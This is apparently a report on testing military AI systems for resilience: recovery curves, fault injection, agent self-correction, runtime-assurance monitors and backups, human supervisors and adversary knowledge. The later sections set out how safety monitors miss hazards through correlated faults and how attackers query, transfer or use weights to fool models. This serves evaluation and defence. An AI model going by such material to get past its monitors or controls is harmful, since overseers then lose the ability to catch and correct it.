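Suppose two detectors normally have a recall of 0.90. A disturbance immediately cuts both to 0.60, and recall then rises in a straight line back to 0.90, taking 10 minutes for one detector and 60 for the other. The lost performance is the triangular area between normal and actual recall, which is ½ × 0.30 × 10 = 1.5 performance-minutes for the faster detector and ½ × 0.30 × 60 = 9 for the slower one. If ten vehicles pass every minute, the faster detector misses about 15 more than it normally would, and the slower one about 90 more. A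 test that recorded only the depth of the drop would rate the two detectors as equal.

The area can't replace the other measures, because very different failures can have the same one:

| Invented failure | Depth | Time to recover | Lost performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall falls to 0.60 and returns in a straight line | 0.30 | 10 minutes | 1.5 |
| Recall falls to 0.60 and returns in a straight line | 0.30 | 60 minutes | 9 |
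| Recall falls to zero, then returns all at once | 0.90 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 1.5 |
| Recall falls to 0.85, then returns all at once | 0.05 | 30 minutes | 1.5 |

A crew sorting archive footage would hardly notice the half-hour at 0.85 and could wait out the short blackout, but a convoy that relies on the drone for warnings could lose a vehicle during the blackout. If the mission requires a minimum level of performance, testers should also report how long the system stays below it. With a minimum of 0.75, the two detectors that recover in a straight line spend 5 and 30 minutes below it.

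*Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) combines several definitions of resilience from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology into one. The combined definition covers the magnitude, impact and duration of a disruption, which correspond roughly to the depth, area and width of the curve. It also requires full recovery "in a time frame consistent with mission needs", so a tester can't judge a recovery time without knowing the mission. It is broader than the CDAO's definition because it includes preparing for disruptions and withstanding them, which the CDAO would partly call robustness. A contractor could therefore call a model resilient because it rarely fails, without evidence of what happens when it fails.

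Before they draw the curve, testers have to decide, among other details, when to start timing the recovery. If the drone's detections resume one second after the four-second glare ends, the recovery time is five seconds from the start of the glare and one second from its end. The first figure matters to the operator, while the second is more informative about the model. If the disturbance doesn't end, as when a force moves into snow for the winter, only the first figure can be measured.

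The European Defence Agency's metric, mean time to recovery, can hide trials that never recover. If nine of ten trials recover in 10 minutes and the tenth is still failing when testing ends, the mean of the completed recoveries is 10 minutes, the same as if all ten had recovered. A few long recoveries can also distort the mean. Nine recoveries of 2 minutes and one of 82 average 10 minutes, but nine of those ten would meet a five-minute limit, whereas ten recoveries of 10 minutes would all miss it. The share of trials that recover within the mission's time limit is usually more informative than the mean, and it counts a trial that never recovers as a failure.

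The curve also needs more data than a single flight provides. With ten vehicles a minute, one extra miss changes that minute's recall by 0.10. Measuring a recall near 0.75 to within 0.05, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 288 vehicles for each minute of the curve, or 29 flights. Averaging the flights can also hide how individual flights recovered. If half of them recover suddenly after 2 minutes and the rest suddenly after 20, the average curve has a long plateau at a level that no single flight showed. Testers should keep the recovery time of every flight as well as the average curve.

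### Models whose outputs affect later inputs

The drone's detector processes each frame separately, so when the glare ends, the next clear frame gets the same label it would have got without any glare. For a model like this, measuring automatic recovery adds almost nothing to measuring robustness, because accuracy on glare-affected frames and accuracy on clear ones together describe its behaviour.

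A tracker works differently. It follows one vehicle from frame to frame by predicting where the vehicle will be next and searching near that point, so each estimate depends on the last. If e(t) is the error in the estimated position at frame t, a simple model of what happens after the disturbance is

e(t + 1) = a · e(t).

The error shrinks when a is below 1 and grows when a is above 1. For example, three trackers might each have an error of 20 metres at the end of the glare. With a at 0.8, the error falls below 1 metre after 14 frames. With a at 1, it stays at 20 metres, and with a at 1.1, it reaches 52 metres after ten frames. All three trackers might have performed equally well during the glare, so a robustness test that ended with the glare could not distinguish them.

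Real trackers often recover from small disturbances but not from large ones. For example, the drone's tracker might predict positions as if vehicles kept a constant speed, and search within 30 metres of each prediction. Suppose a truck travelling at 15 metres a second stops just as the glare begins. After one second of glare, the prediction is 15 metres off and the tracker finds the truck again. After four seconds, it is 60 metres off and the truck is outside the search area. If another truck in the column is inside that area, the tracker follows it instead, and the operator sees a steady box on the screen with no sign of a problem. A test that used only one-second disturbances would miss this, so testers need to lengthen the disturbance until recovery fails.

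When a controller steers the drone using the detector's output, each detection affects what the camera shows next. If a wrong detection turns the drone away from the road, the mission can still be failing even after the detector has recovered, because the camera shows only fields and there are no trucks in view to detect.

An error can last much longer in an agent with memory. The invented language-model agent from earlier, which reads the drone's detections and files reports, might note at step 3 that a barn is empty. If the detector finds a tank there at step 8, that correct label does not by itself change the note, and the agent may still rely on the note when it plans a route past the barn at step 12. Recovery is complete only when the note, the route and any report that mentioned the barn have all been corrected. The time this takes is hard to measure unless the developer has recorded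 which notes and actions depended on which detections.

Eigner and colleagues reviewed attacks on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. They found that researchers often took attacks designed for single images and repeated them at many time steps, ignoring how one decision leads to the next. Early experiments also let the attacker change the whole input at every step. Constant disturbance can show how badly an agent performs under attack, but it leaves no time to observe a recovery. A later method that Eigner and colleagues describe is closer to what a recovery test needs, because the attacker disturbs only part of the input, and only sporadically.

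### Injecting faults

Testers can wait for failures to happen, but rare ones may not occur during the test, and testers seldom know exactly when a natural failure began. Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose at a known time. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a fault, its size and its duration.
2. Run the system without the fault to record its normal behaviour.
3. Run it again in the same conditions and inject the fault.
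4. End the fault and continue with the same inputs as in the normal run.
5. Compare the two runs until they agree within a set tolerance for a set time, or until the mission's time limit expires.

After the fault ends, both runs receive the same inputs, so any lasting difference comes from something the system has retained. To find out what, testers can clear the system's memory and continue the run. If the difference disappears, the error was in the memory and restarting the system is a workable way to recover. If it remains, the fault may have altered a saved file, a setting or the model's weights.

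This direct comparison works with recorded video for a detector or tracker. It doesn't work for a drone that steers itself, because a different turn changes what its camera sees. There, testers have to use a simulator, or fly many missions and randomly choose which ones get the fault. If a hypothetical drone is still following the right truck one minute later in 36 of 40 normal flights and 26 of 40 flights with a fault, the fault's lasting effect is a drop of 25 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error is about 17 points either way, so even 80 flights give only a rough estimate. Testers also need repeated runs for language models, because developers usually let them choose words partly at random. Two runs can therefore differ even without a fault, and testers have to measure that ordinary variation first.

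The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) provides a useful starting list of faults. Its definition of failure covers human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, degraded communications, coding errors, cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. It also includes a "perceived" loss of function. A crew that wrongly believes its drone has failed may switch it off, and the mission loses the drone as it would in a real failure. A recovery test can include this case by giving the crew a false warning and timing how long they take to establish that nothing is wrong.

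Testing only with fog and glare would leave much of that list untested. Eigner and colleagues warn that malformed data can put an AI system into a state its designers never intended. This can happen without an attacker, because programs can interpret even common data formats differently. For the drone, testers could send a position message with a missing field, a video frame with the wrong timestamp, or the same command twice. They could then check whether the system rejects the bad message, reports it, and still accepts the next good one.

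Testers need a reference point for the size of a fault. For hardware, Pomales advises testing up to the defined bounds if a programme has set them, and testing to failure if it hasn't. Applied to faults, testing to failure would mean lengthening a loss of the video link until the drone no longer recovers within the time limit. A commander learns more from "recovers from link losses of up to 40 seconds" than from knowing that the drone passed a test with a 10-second loss.

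### Self-correction

After automatic recovery from glare, the model has better input. Self-correction is harder because the input may be fine and the mistake may lie in the model's reasoning or memory. The model also has to find the mistake and replace it with something better.

A contractor may report that an agent corrects 30 percent of its errors when it reviews its work. That figure is incomplete, because a review can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Write p for accuracy before the review, c for the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and h for the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is

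p′ = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)c,

so the review helps only if (1 − p)c is greater than ph. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one, and c must therefore be more than nine times h. Some invented figures show how much this matters:

| Type of review | p | c | h | p′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rereads its own work | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Agent rereads its own work | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.885 |
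| Agent checks against a second, lower pass by the drone | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.971 |

The same review improves the weak agent and makes the strong one slightly worse. An evaluator should therefore ask for both c and h, measured on tasks about as difficult as those the agent will face.

The invented second pass does better because it provides outside feedback, which is information the model did not produce. Rereading can reveal an arithmetic error, because the agent already has everything it needs to redo the sum, but it can't reveal what was behind a tree in a single blurred frame. Outside feedback might come from another sensor, an operator, or a program that reports an error when the agent gives it a bad command. This feedback can be wrong, and an adversary may be able to forge it. An agent that abandons a correct answer whenever something contradicts it would do well in a test with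 accurate feedback but badly in one with spoofed messages.

Testers can give the agent outside feedback without meaning to. If they ask "are you sure?" only after wrong answers, the question reveals that the answer is wrong. The test then overstates what the agent could do alone, and it can't measure h because the agent never reviews a right answer. In a sound test, testers request a review of every answer, or of a random selection, and report results separately for four conditions: no request to review, a general request, a statement that an error exists, and new evidence from a tool or sensor. In the field, somebody would have to find an error before telling the agent that one exists.

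Recovery may also depend on where the mistake came from. Testers can place the same false sentence in the agent's own notes, an operator's message or a sensor log, and compare how often the agent challenges it. An agent that readily corrects operators but rarely challenges its own notes would score well in a test that used only operator mistakes.

### Errors over long tasks

Small error rates add up when an agent takes many steps. If each step is right with a probability of 0.99 and the errors are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Self-correction can improve this a great deal. If the agent catches and undoes a share r of its errors before they affect anything else, the chance that no error survives is

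(1 − 0.01(1 − r))¹⁰⁰.

Catching half of the errors raises the chance of completing a long task successfully to 61 percent, and catching nine in ten raises it to 90 percent. Without correction, an agent would need to be right on 99.9 percent of steps to reach 90 percent. Over a long task, a moderately accurate agent that reliably undoes its errors can therefore outperform a more accurate one that never does.

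The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for an agent that reads its own earlier work. In a simple model, the chance of an error is 1 percent per step until the first error and 5 percent per step afterwards, because the agent is then working from a false record. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 37 percent, since the higher rate applies only after the first error. But the expected number of errors in those 100 steps is about 2.5, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1 percent. A test that scored only perfect runs could not detect this difference.

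Testers can use fault injection to measure how a false note in an AI system's memory affects its later error rate. They plant the note at step 10 in half of the runs, chosen at random, and compare error rates between the two groups from step 11 onwards. They can also clear or correct the note at step 30 in some of the affected runs and check whether the error rate returns to normal. If it does, regular checks of the memory against outside evidence may be enough to contain the damage. If it stays high, the false note has probably spread into other notes.

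The delay before the agent corrects an error also matters, because an error caught on the next step may take one extra step to fix, while one caught 40 steps later may mean redoing all 40. The agent can withdraw a mistaken report if nobody has acted on it, but some actions, such as firing a shell, can't be undone. Testers should therefore record whether each correction came before or after the first irreversible action, and they shouldn't count a correction that came afterwards as a recovery from that error.

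### What can happen during a repair

More can go wrong while people are still working on a fault, as a US Navy test off California showed in July 2025. Reuters reported that August that the Navy had designed the test to showcase the Pentagon's top autonomous drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and, citing a dozen people familiar with the programme, described it as one of a series of recent setbacks in the Pentagon's effort to build an autonomous fleet.

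A log of only the software fix would include one fault and one repair time but omit the collision. Stopping is a common and often sensible response to a fault, but a stopped boat is safe only if everything around it can avoid it. Recovery therefore depends partly on the rest of the group. To test this, evaluators could stop one boat on purpose while the others keep moving, then record how long the others take to detect that it has stopped and how closely they pass. A single incident report can't show how often this happens.

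### The requirement to reprogram in time

Directive 3000.09, which contains the Pentagon's most explicit rule about repair, requires three senior officials to verify before certain autonomous weapons enter service that tests have shown people can reprogram the system "with sufficient rapidity to enable timely correction of any unintended system behaviors". The rule covers behaviour discovered only after fielding, so testers must show that people can fix faults nobody has found yet.

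Only weapons that need a senior review require this demonstration. The Department of Defense exempts several kinds, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and some weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships under an operator's supervision. Under a broader rule in the same directive, testing of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that uses AI must confirm that people can rapidly reprogram its autonomy algorithms "on new input data". The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so neither rule covers the invented reconnaissance drone unless the force arms it.

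Neither rule sets a time limit. A single limit would suit few systems, since a slow repair does more harm when a fault is frequent or the weapon is in wide use. If N weapons are in use, the fault causes an unintended engagement at a rate of λ per weapon per week, and the repair takes T weeks, the expected number of such engagements before the repair is

N · λ · T.

At a rate of 0.0005, keeping that number below 0.1 requires a repair within two weeks for 100 weapons and within about a day and a half for 1,000. The figures are invented, and an evaluator would rarely know λ in advance, but the formula shows why a repair time that was acceptable in a small trial may be too slow after a large purchase. Commanders can also stop using the weapon until the repair is ready. That prevents unintended engagements, but they lose the use of the weapon, and the directive states that minimising failures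 does not mean "never engaging targets".

A test of the requirement should start when the unintended behaviour first occurs and end when corrected weapons are back with their crews. Retraining may be a small part of that period. Here is an invented timeline for an armed version of the drone that has begun to label civilian vans as military trucks:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Somebody notices and reports the pattern | 6 |
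| The developer collects and labels new images | 5 |
| The developer retrains the model | 1 |
| Testers check the new version | 4 |
| The responsible officials approve it | 3 |
| Units receive and install it | 2 |
| Total | 21 |

A demonstration that timed only the retraining would give a recovery time of one day instead of 21, and doubling the speed of the computers would save half a day. The first stage is the hardest to test realistically, because the crew will look harder for errors if they know a test is under way. Testers can plant an error without telling the crew, as long as the drone is carrying no live weapon. The developer shouldn't know which error to expect either, because it could have the images ready.

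Checking the new version takes time because a repair can cause new faults. Training on more images of vans may help the model label vans correctly but also make it more likely to miss small trucks. After initial operational testing, the Department of Defense requires further testing of any change to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. A new operating state may need its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. Each fast repair also leaves the evaluator with less evidence about the version now in use, a problem the Department acknowledges in its testing guidebook.

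Approval can take longer still. A weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures make it substantially different from the system officials approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Correcting the label on vans probably wouldn't require a new review, but retraining the drone for a new country might. An evaluator should ask which kinds of repair the existing approval covers, and time at least one repair that needs a new review.

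AI coding tools may reduce the time needed to write a fix, but not necessarily the time needed to check it. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued an instruction on AI-assisted software development that took effect on 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Under the instruction, AI-generated code is treated as unverified, and people must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records could help them trace a faulty repair.

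The quickest repair is often to load an older or alternative model, as the operator of the hypothetical detector B did in ten minutes. If a programme has documented procedures for such a swap, Pomales advises testers to explore them. The most informative trial would use an ordinary crew with no contractor present, working from the written procedure on the equipment they have in the field. Testers should measure performance after the swap, because an older model brings back whatever faults the newer one had fixed. A swap differs from handing control to a backup during the mission, which has to happen too fast for people to carry out.

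The wording of these rules may change. The directive's text dates from January 2023, and in June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the secretary of war to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Neither of the 2023 rules contains a number, so a programme that needs a testable repair time has to write one into its own requirements, along with the events that start and end the measurement.

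## Can a backup controller make an unreliable model safe to use?

A drone heading for a hillside has only seconds to recover, and replacing a faulty model takes minutes at best. Runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler backup, is designed to act within those seconds, before anyone knows what went wrong. How much safety it adds depends on the quality of the monitor and the backup, and on whether the task has a safe state that conventional software can check.

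### The parts and how they work together

Suppose a learned model steers the invented reconnaissance drone, which must stay at least 100 metres above the ground. The model proposes a command many times a second. A monitor checks the drone's height and speed, and a decision module uses the result to send either the model's command or the backup's to the motors. The backup is a short conventional program that levels the drone and makes it climb. The design also needs a rule for giving control back to the model.

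The switch has to come well before the drone reaches 100 metres. If the drone is descending at speed v, can slow its descent at a rate of at most a, and needs a time τ to switch, its height above the limit must be at least

h = vτ + v² / (2a).

A drone descending at 20 metres a second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, travels 10 metres before it starts braking and another 40 before it stops. If it is only 45 metres above the limit, it has not yet broken the rule, but it will, even if the monitor reacts at once. *Certified Control* (2021) therefore defines a recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. The backup has to take over while the system is still inside that region.

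No short formula describes the recovery region for an aircraft among mountains, so the computer can instead keep simulating the backup's escape manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position and switch to the backup when the predicted path leaves too little room. Hobbs and colleagues point out that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise. But because the computer checks each escape path in flight, engineers don't have to prove the backup safe in advance. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft can follow the last one that passed the check. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, applied such checks to neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft. The checks prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

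The simplest rule for switching back returns control to the model as soon as the danger has passed. But if the model keeps commanding a descent, the drone will bounce up and down at the edge of the recovery region. Engineers can instead latch the backup, so it stays in control until a separate condition holds, such as ten seconds of level flight or an operator's approval. Latching prevents the bouncing but leaves less time for the mission.

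The altitude monitor works in the same way whatever caused the model to dive. The Department of Defense describes a different kind of decision module, which judges whether the model is dependable at that moment. It might ask four questions:

- Did the model seldom or never meet the system's present state while it was learning?
- Does the input differ from everything in the data that developers used to train, validate and test the model?
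- Has the model produced an output unlike any it gave during learning?
- Would a very small change in the input change the output?

Even correct answers to these four questions are only indirect evidence of danger. None of them is about whether the drone is about to hit the ground, and a model can be wrong about a familiar scene or right about a strange one. Three of the questions concern unfamiliarity, which is hard to detect when a new input closely resembles familiar ones. The module can answer the question about small changes by altering the input slightly and running the model again, which takes extra computation.

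### From Simplex to fighter aircraft

The design goes back to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, and the Department of Defense cites a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues for the decision module. Engineers first proposed Simplex as a safe way to try out new, complex controllers and to update controllers while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the classic version, in which engineers certify the decision module and the backup beforehand and leave the complex controller uncertified. The switching rule still has to be designed for each system.

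Military aviation has the longest record with a related system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which software backs up a human pilot instead of a learned model. Most earlier systems on fighters warned the pilot and relied on them to act. Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011) argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test* that any further large reduction in accidents would require a system that takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and then hands control back. On the F-16, Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. It flies the manoeuvre if that path would come too close to the mapped terrain.

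One series of F-16 tests involved 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of the F-16 deaths that occur when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. The saves are stronger evidence than the 98 percent figure because they happened in service, although some of the pilots might have pulled up in time without help.

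Auto GCAS works partly because it rarely intervenes. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false pull-up. The system does not activate during landing, aerial refuelling or very slow flight, so an evaluator has to count those phases as unprotected.

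The backup also needs upkeep and redesign. Air Force testers still check fixes for Auto GCAS problems found in the field, according to the Air Force Reserve Command. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests* (Trombetta, 2016) explores a system for heavy aircraft that chooses among several escape paths.

Learned controllers have flown on the X-62A, a modified F-16 also known as VISTA. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aircraft as able to fight live air-to-air engagements under an AI agent's control, and links its recent flights to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. But tests on the X-62A do not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries, so success in them is weak evidence of how a controller would perform in unfamiliar conditions or against a determined enemy.

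*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes how the X-62A's own runtime assurance keeps experiments within a small part of the F-16's flight envelope. If an experiment crosses a limit, safety trips switch off the experimental software and restore the normal F-16 controls. A safety pilot can also take over at any time. The researchers analysed the hazards of a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly in formation with another aircraft, with a further layer to prevent collisions. Their plan allowed flights only in daylight and good visibility, with no other traffic nearby apart from a photo aircraft. Such a test could show that the protective layers work together, but not how they would perform at night or in cloud.

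In September 2024, engineers flew a newer kind of runtime assurance on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that blends two commands instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup's command, with λ = e^(−β · max(0, m)).

Here m is the remaining safety margin. λ is close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot has control, and 1 at the limit, where the backup has control. The constant β determines how late the backup steps in. Pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the system passed all 14 tests.

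Fourteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19 percent, even if the tests were independent and alike. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the engineers had modelled. The aircraft also bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The mathematical guarantee treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, which develops such safety systems, so an independent repeat of the tests would be valuable.

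In these tests the system supervised a human pilot, not a learned model. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related system that supervised a neural network, but only in simulation, using a model of the X-62A.

### What testers have to verify

The Department of Defense lists six matters for testers to verify. The right-hand column applies them to the invented drone.

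| What testers must verify | Example for the drone |
|---|---|
| The monitor can reliably identify in real time when the model is and is not dependable | Measure missed hazards and needless switches in snow and at dusk as well as in summer |
| Switching to the backup and back again is timely, effective and reliable | Time the interval from a dangerous command to the start of the climb |
| The backup performs the mission adequately when it takes over | Start the backup during a steep dive, not only from level flight |
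| The parts do not interact in harmful ways | Check whether the backup climbs into cloud, where the model fails again |
| Any human backup has no serious problems with attention, fatigue, response time or bias | Hand over control without warning near the end of a shift |
| The whole arrangement works within the available power and cooling | Run the model, monitor and backup together on a hot day |

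Hobbs and colleagues argue that runtime assurance simplifies verification, while the Department of Defense warns that it can make testing considerably harder. Both can be right. Engineers can prove that the drone stays above 100 metres without analysing the model. But a commander also wants to know whether it will find the trucks, which now depends on the model, the backup and how often control passes between them.

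Testers can measure needless switches without letting the backup fly. A pilot or an established controller stays in charge while they record when the monitor would have switched. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe an earlier flight test, Have Raider, that used a mid-air collision avoidance system in this way. The method gives a rate of needless switches under realistic conditions, but doesn't test the switch or the backup. To test those, testers need to inject faults and check whether the monitor switches too late or returns control too early.

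### How much safety the combination adds

In a hypothetical test, the drone's model would cause a hazard in 2 percent of runs. The monitor catches 95 percent of those in time, but it also switches to the backup in 5 percent of the runs that would have been safe. The backup fails in 4 percent of the runs where it takes over. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, that is, that the monitor and the backup are equally reliable whatever caused the model's error.

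| What happens in 10,000 runs | Runs | Expected hazards |
|---|---|---|
| The model is hazardous and the monitor misses it | 10 | 10 |
| The model is hazardous and the backup takes over | 190 | 7.6 |
| The model is safe but the backup takes over | 490 | 19.6 |
| The model is safe and stays in control | 9,310 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 37.2 |

The hazard rate falls from 2 percent to about 0.37 percent. Nearly three quarters of the remaining hazards come from failures of the backup, and more than half of the total come from runs in which the backup didn't need to take over.

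Write m for the model's hazard rate, c for the share of hazards that the monitor catches, f for the rate of needless switches in safe runs, and b for the backup's failure rate. The total is

R = m(1 − c) + b[mc + (1 − m)f].

A perfect catch rate would reduce R to about 0.28 percent. Halving the needless switches would have almost the same effect, and halving the backup's failure rate would reduce R to 0.24 percent. A contractor who reports only the catch rate therefore leaves out the figures that matter most in this example.

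The backup can also make the drone less safe if the model is already good. Suppose a later version of the model is hazardous in only 0.1 percent of runs, while the monitor and backup stay the same. R is then about 0.21 percent, so the drone would be safer without the backup. The backup reduces risk only if the model is hazardous in more than about 0.22 percent of runs. A backup that never failed would remove this problem, which is why engineers put so much effort into verifying the backup. The drone would still lose missions to needless switches, since the backup takes over in 680 of the 10,000 runs and the model would have been safe in 490 of those.

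### When the same condition defeats several parts

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate computing systems remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design flaws, which are common in learned components. Suppose low sun causes half of the drone's hazardous runs by dazzling a camera that both the model and the monitor use, and the monitor misses all of these. Of the 200 hazardous runs in 10,000, it misses the 100 with low sun and 5 of the others. The backup takes over in 585 runs and fails in about 23. Adding the 105 missed runs gives about 128 failures, or 1.3 percent, which is more than three times the rate if the model's and monitor's errors were independent. If low sun caused every hazardous run, the rate would be 2.2 percent, slightly worse than the 2 percent with no monitor or backup.

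Testing each part separately can miss conditions that make the model and the monitor fail together. If testers send the monitor dangerous commands on a clear day, it may well catch 95 percent of them. They also have to fly towards a low sun and see what the monitor does when the sun causes the model to fail.

The backup can also share a weakness with the model. Suppose jamming of satellite navigation causes the model's errors, and the backup relies on the same signal and fails in half of the 190 runs where it is needed. The hazard rate is then 1.2 percent, even if the monitor works as well as before.

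A different sensor for the monitor helps against dazzle, and a backup that can fly without satellite navigation helps against jamming. Separate computers may also help. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the decision module and the backup both run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. Bad data can also make a backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe a navigation failure that could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system monitors its supporting equipment for such failures and does not activate if it finds one, which avoids that crash but leaves the pilot without protection.

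### How far the approach reaches

Runtime assurance is strongest where engineers can express safety limits as formulas, such as a minimum altitude, a no-fly zone or a maximum g-force. Even these limits can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a boundary at the same time. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first might pull up and fly into forbidden airspace, which may be acceptable in peacetime but might not be over a border.

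Target recognition has no safety limit equivalent to an aircraft's minimum altitude. Conventional software can still catch some errors by checking whether a label is plausible. If each pixel covers 5 centimetres of ground, an object 80 pixels long is 4 metres long and is probably not a tank. This size check would reject many cars labelled as tanks, but not a tank-sized truck or a good decoy.

Which fallback is safe also depends on how the model is used. An armed drone can hold fire when the monitor flags a label as doubtful. But if a convoy relies on the drone for warnings, withholding the label may endanger the crews, who may take silence to mean that the road is clear.

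Researchers have extended Simplex to perception, and in *Synergistic Simplex* the learned and safety parts cooperate more closely than in earlier versions. This could reduce needless switches. But if the safety part starts to use the model's output, the model's errors can spread to it, so testers would need to check whether the two parts still fail independently.

A monitor is even less effective at checking advice from a language model. Suppose a staff officer asks an assistant which of three bridges a fuel convoy should use. Software can check that the bridge exists, that it can carry the trucks and that the distances add up, but not whether the assistant has overlooked a report of an ambush or misjudged its importance. No simpler program can give equally broad advice, so the officer is usually the backup.

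### People as the backup

Kroll and Berzins (2022) write in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that people who supervise automated systems are often ineffective. Supervisors may misunderstand which mode the system is in, rely on it too much, or tire of alarms and long watches. They can also lose their skills through lack of practice, and this can get worse as the model improves because they take over less often.

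Even trained pilots who are already at the controls can fail to avoid danger. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain. This is a share of deaths, not a failure rate, because it does not count the times that pilots recovered. It also concerns pilots who were already flying, not operators taking over from a model.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which warnings had no effect. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit warned him about his altitude, and his instructor, who was watching from another aircraft and could not take control, called three times for him to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up less than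 3,000 feet above the ground.

Even alert people leave themselves little time to recover. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and started a hard recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Engineers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less time than that to spare, it does not interfere with an alert pilot. The pilots in the study knew they were approaching the ground, but an operator watching several drones would first have to notice an alarm, find the right screen and understand what was happening.

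Allowing for that delay makes the monitor switch much earlier. If the drone's operator needs eight seconds to take over instead of the half-second software needs, the formula for the recovery region gives 160 + 40 = 200 metres above the limit instead of 50. In hilly country the drone might often fly that low safely, so the operator would get more needless alarms and might start to ignore them.

For the language-model assistant, the officer has to act as both monitor and backup. Suppose 2 percent of the assistant's recommendations are hazardous, the officer rejects 40 percent of those and 5 percent of the sound ones, and 10 percent of the officer's replacements are hazardous. By the same formula, the overall rate is about 1.8 percent, only slightly below the 2 percent from accepting every recommendation. If the officer rejected 95 percent of the hazardous recommendations, the rate would be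 about 0.8 percent.

An evaluator can measure these rates by mixing known errors into a normal day's recommendations without telling the officer which ones are wrong. The test should also vary what other information the officer can see. An officer who sees only the assistant's summary may be unable to spot a convincing mistake, but the original patrol reports might reveal the ambush near the bridge.

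## How much should a test assume the attacker knows about the model?

Snow and glare degrade a model by accident, but an opponent can search for the inputs that cause the most errors. The opponent may do this without touching the drone, its software or its training data, for example by painting a vehicle, distorting a radio message or planting a document that a language model will process. Before a red team tries such attacks, the evaluator has to decide how much to tell it about the model.

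### Levels of knowledge

An opponent who knows nothing about the invented drone's model can still use ordinary camouflage, or a pattern that has fooled other models. An opponent who can query the model, perhaps because a captured drone still works, can try many patterns and keep the ones that lower its confidence. An opponent who can't query it can practise on a similar model and hope for transfer, where an input designed to fool one model also fools another. An opponent with white-box knowledge has the model's weights and can calculate which changes to the input raise its error most.

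Researchers use the term "black-box" inconsistently. It often describes an attacker who can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. But *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses it for an attacker who has no access to the model and has to train a substitute. An evaluator who reads that a system "withstood black-box attacks" should ask whether the red team could query it.

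An opponent's knowledge also grows during a war. Suppose the opponent recovers a readable copy of the model from one in twenty of the drones it brings down. After 40 losses, the chance that it has at least one copy is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

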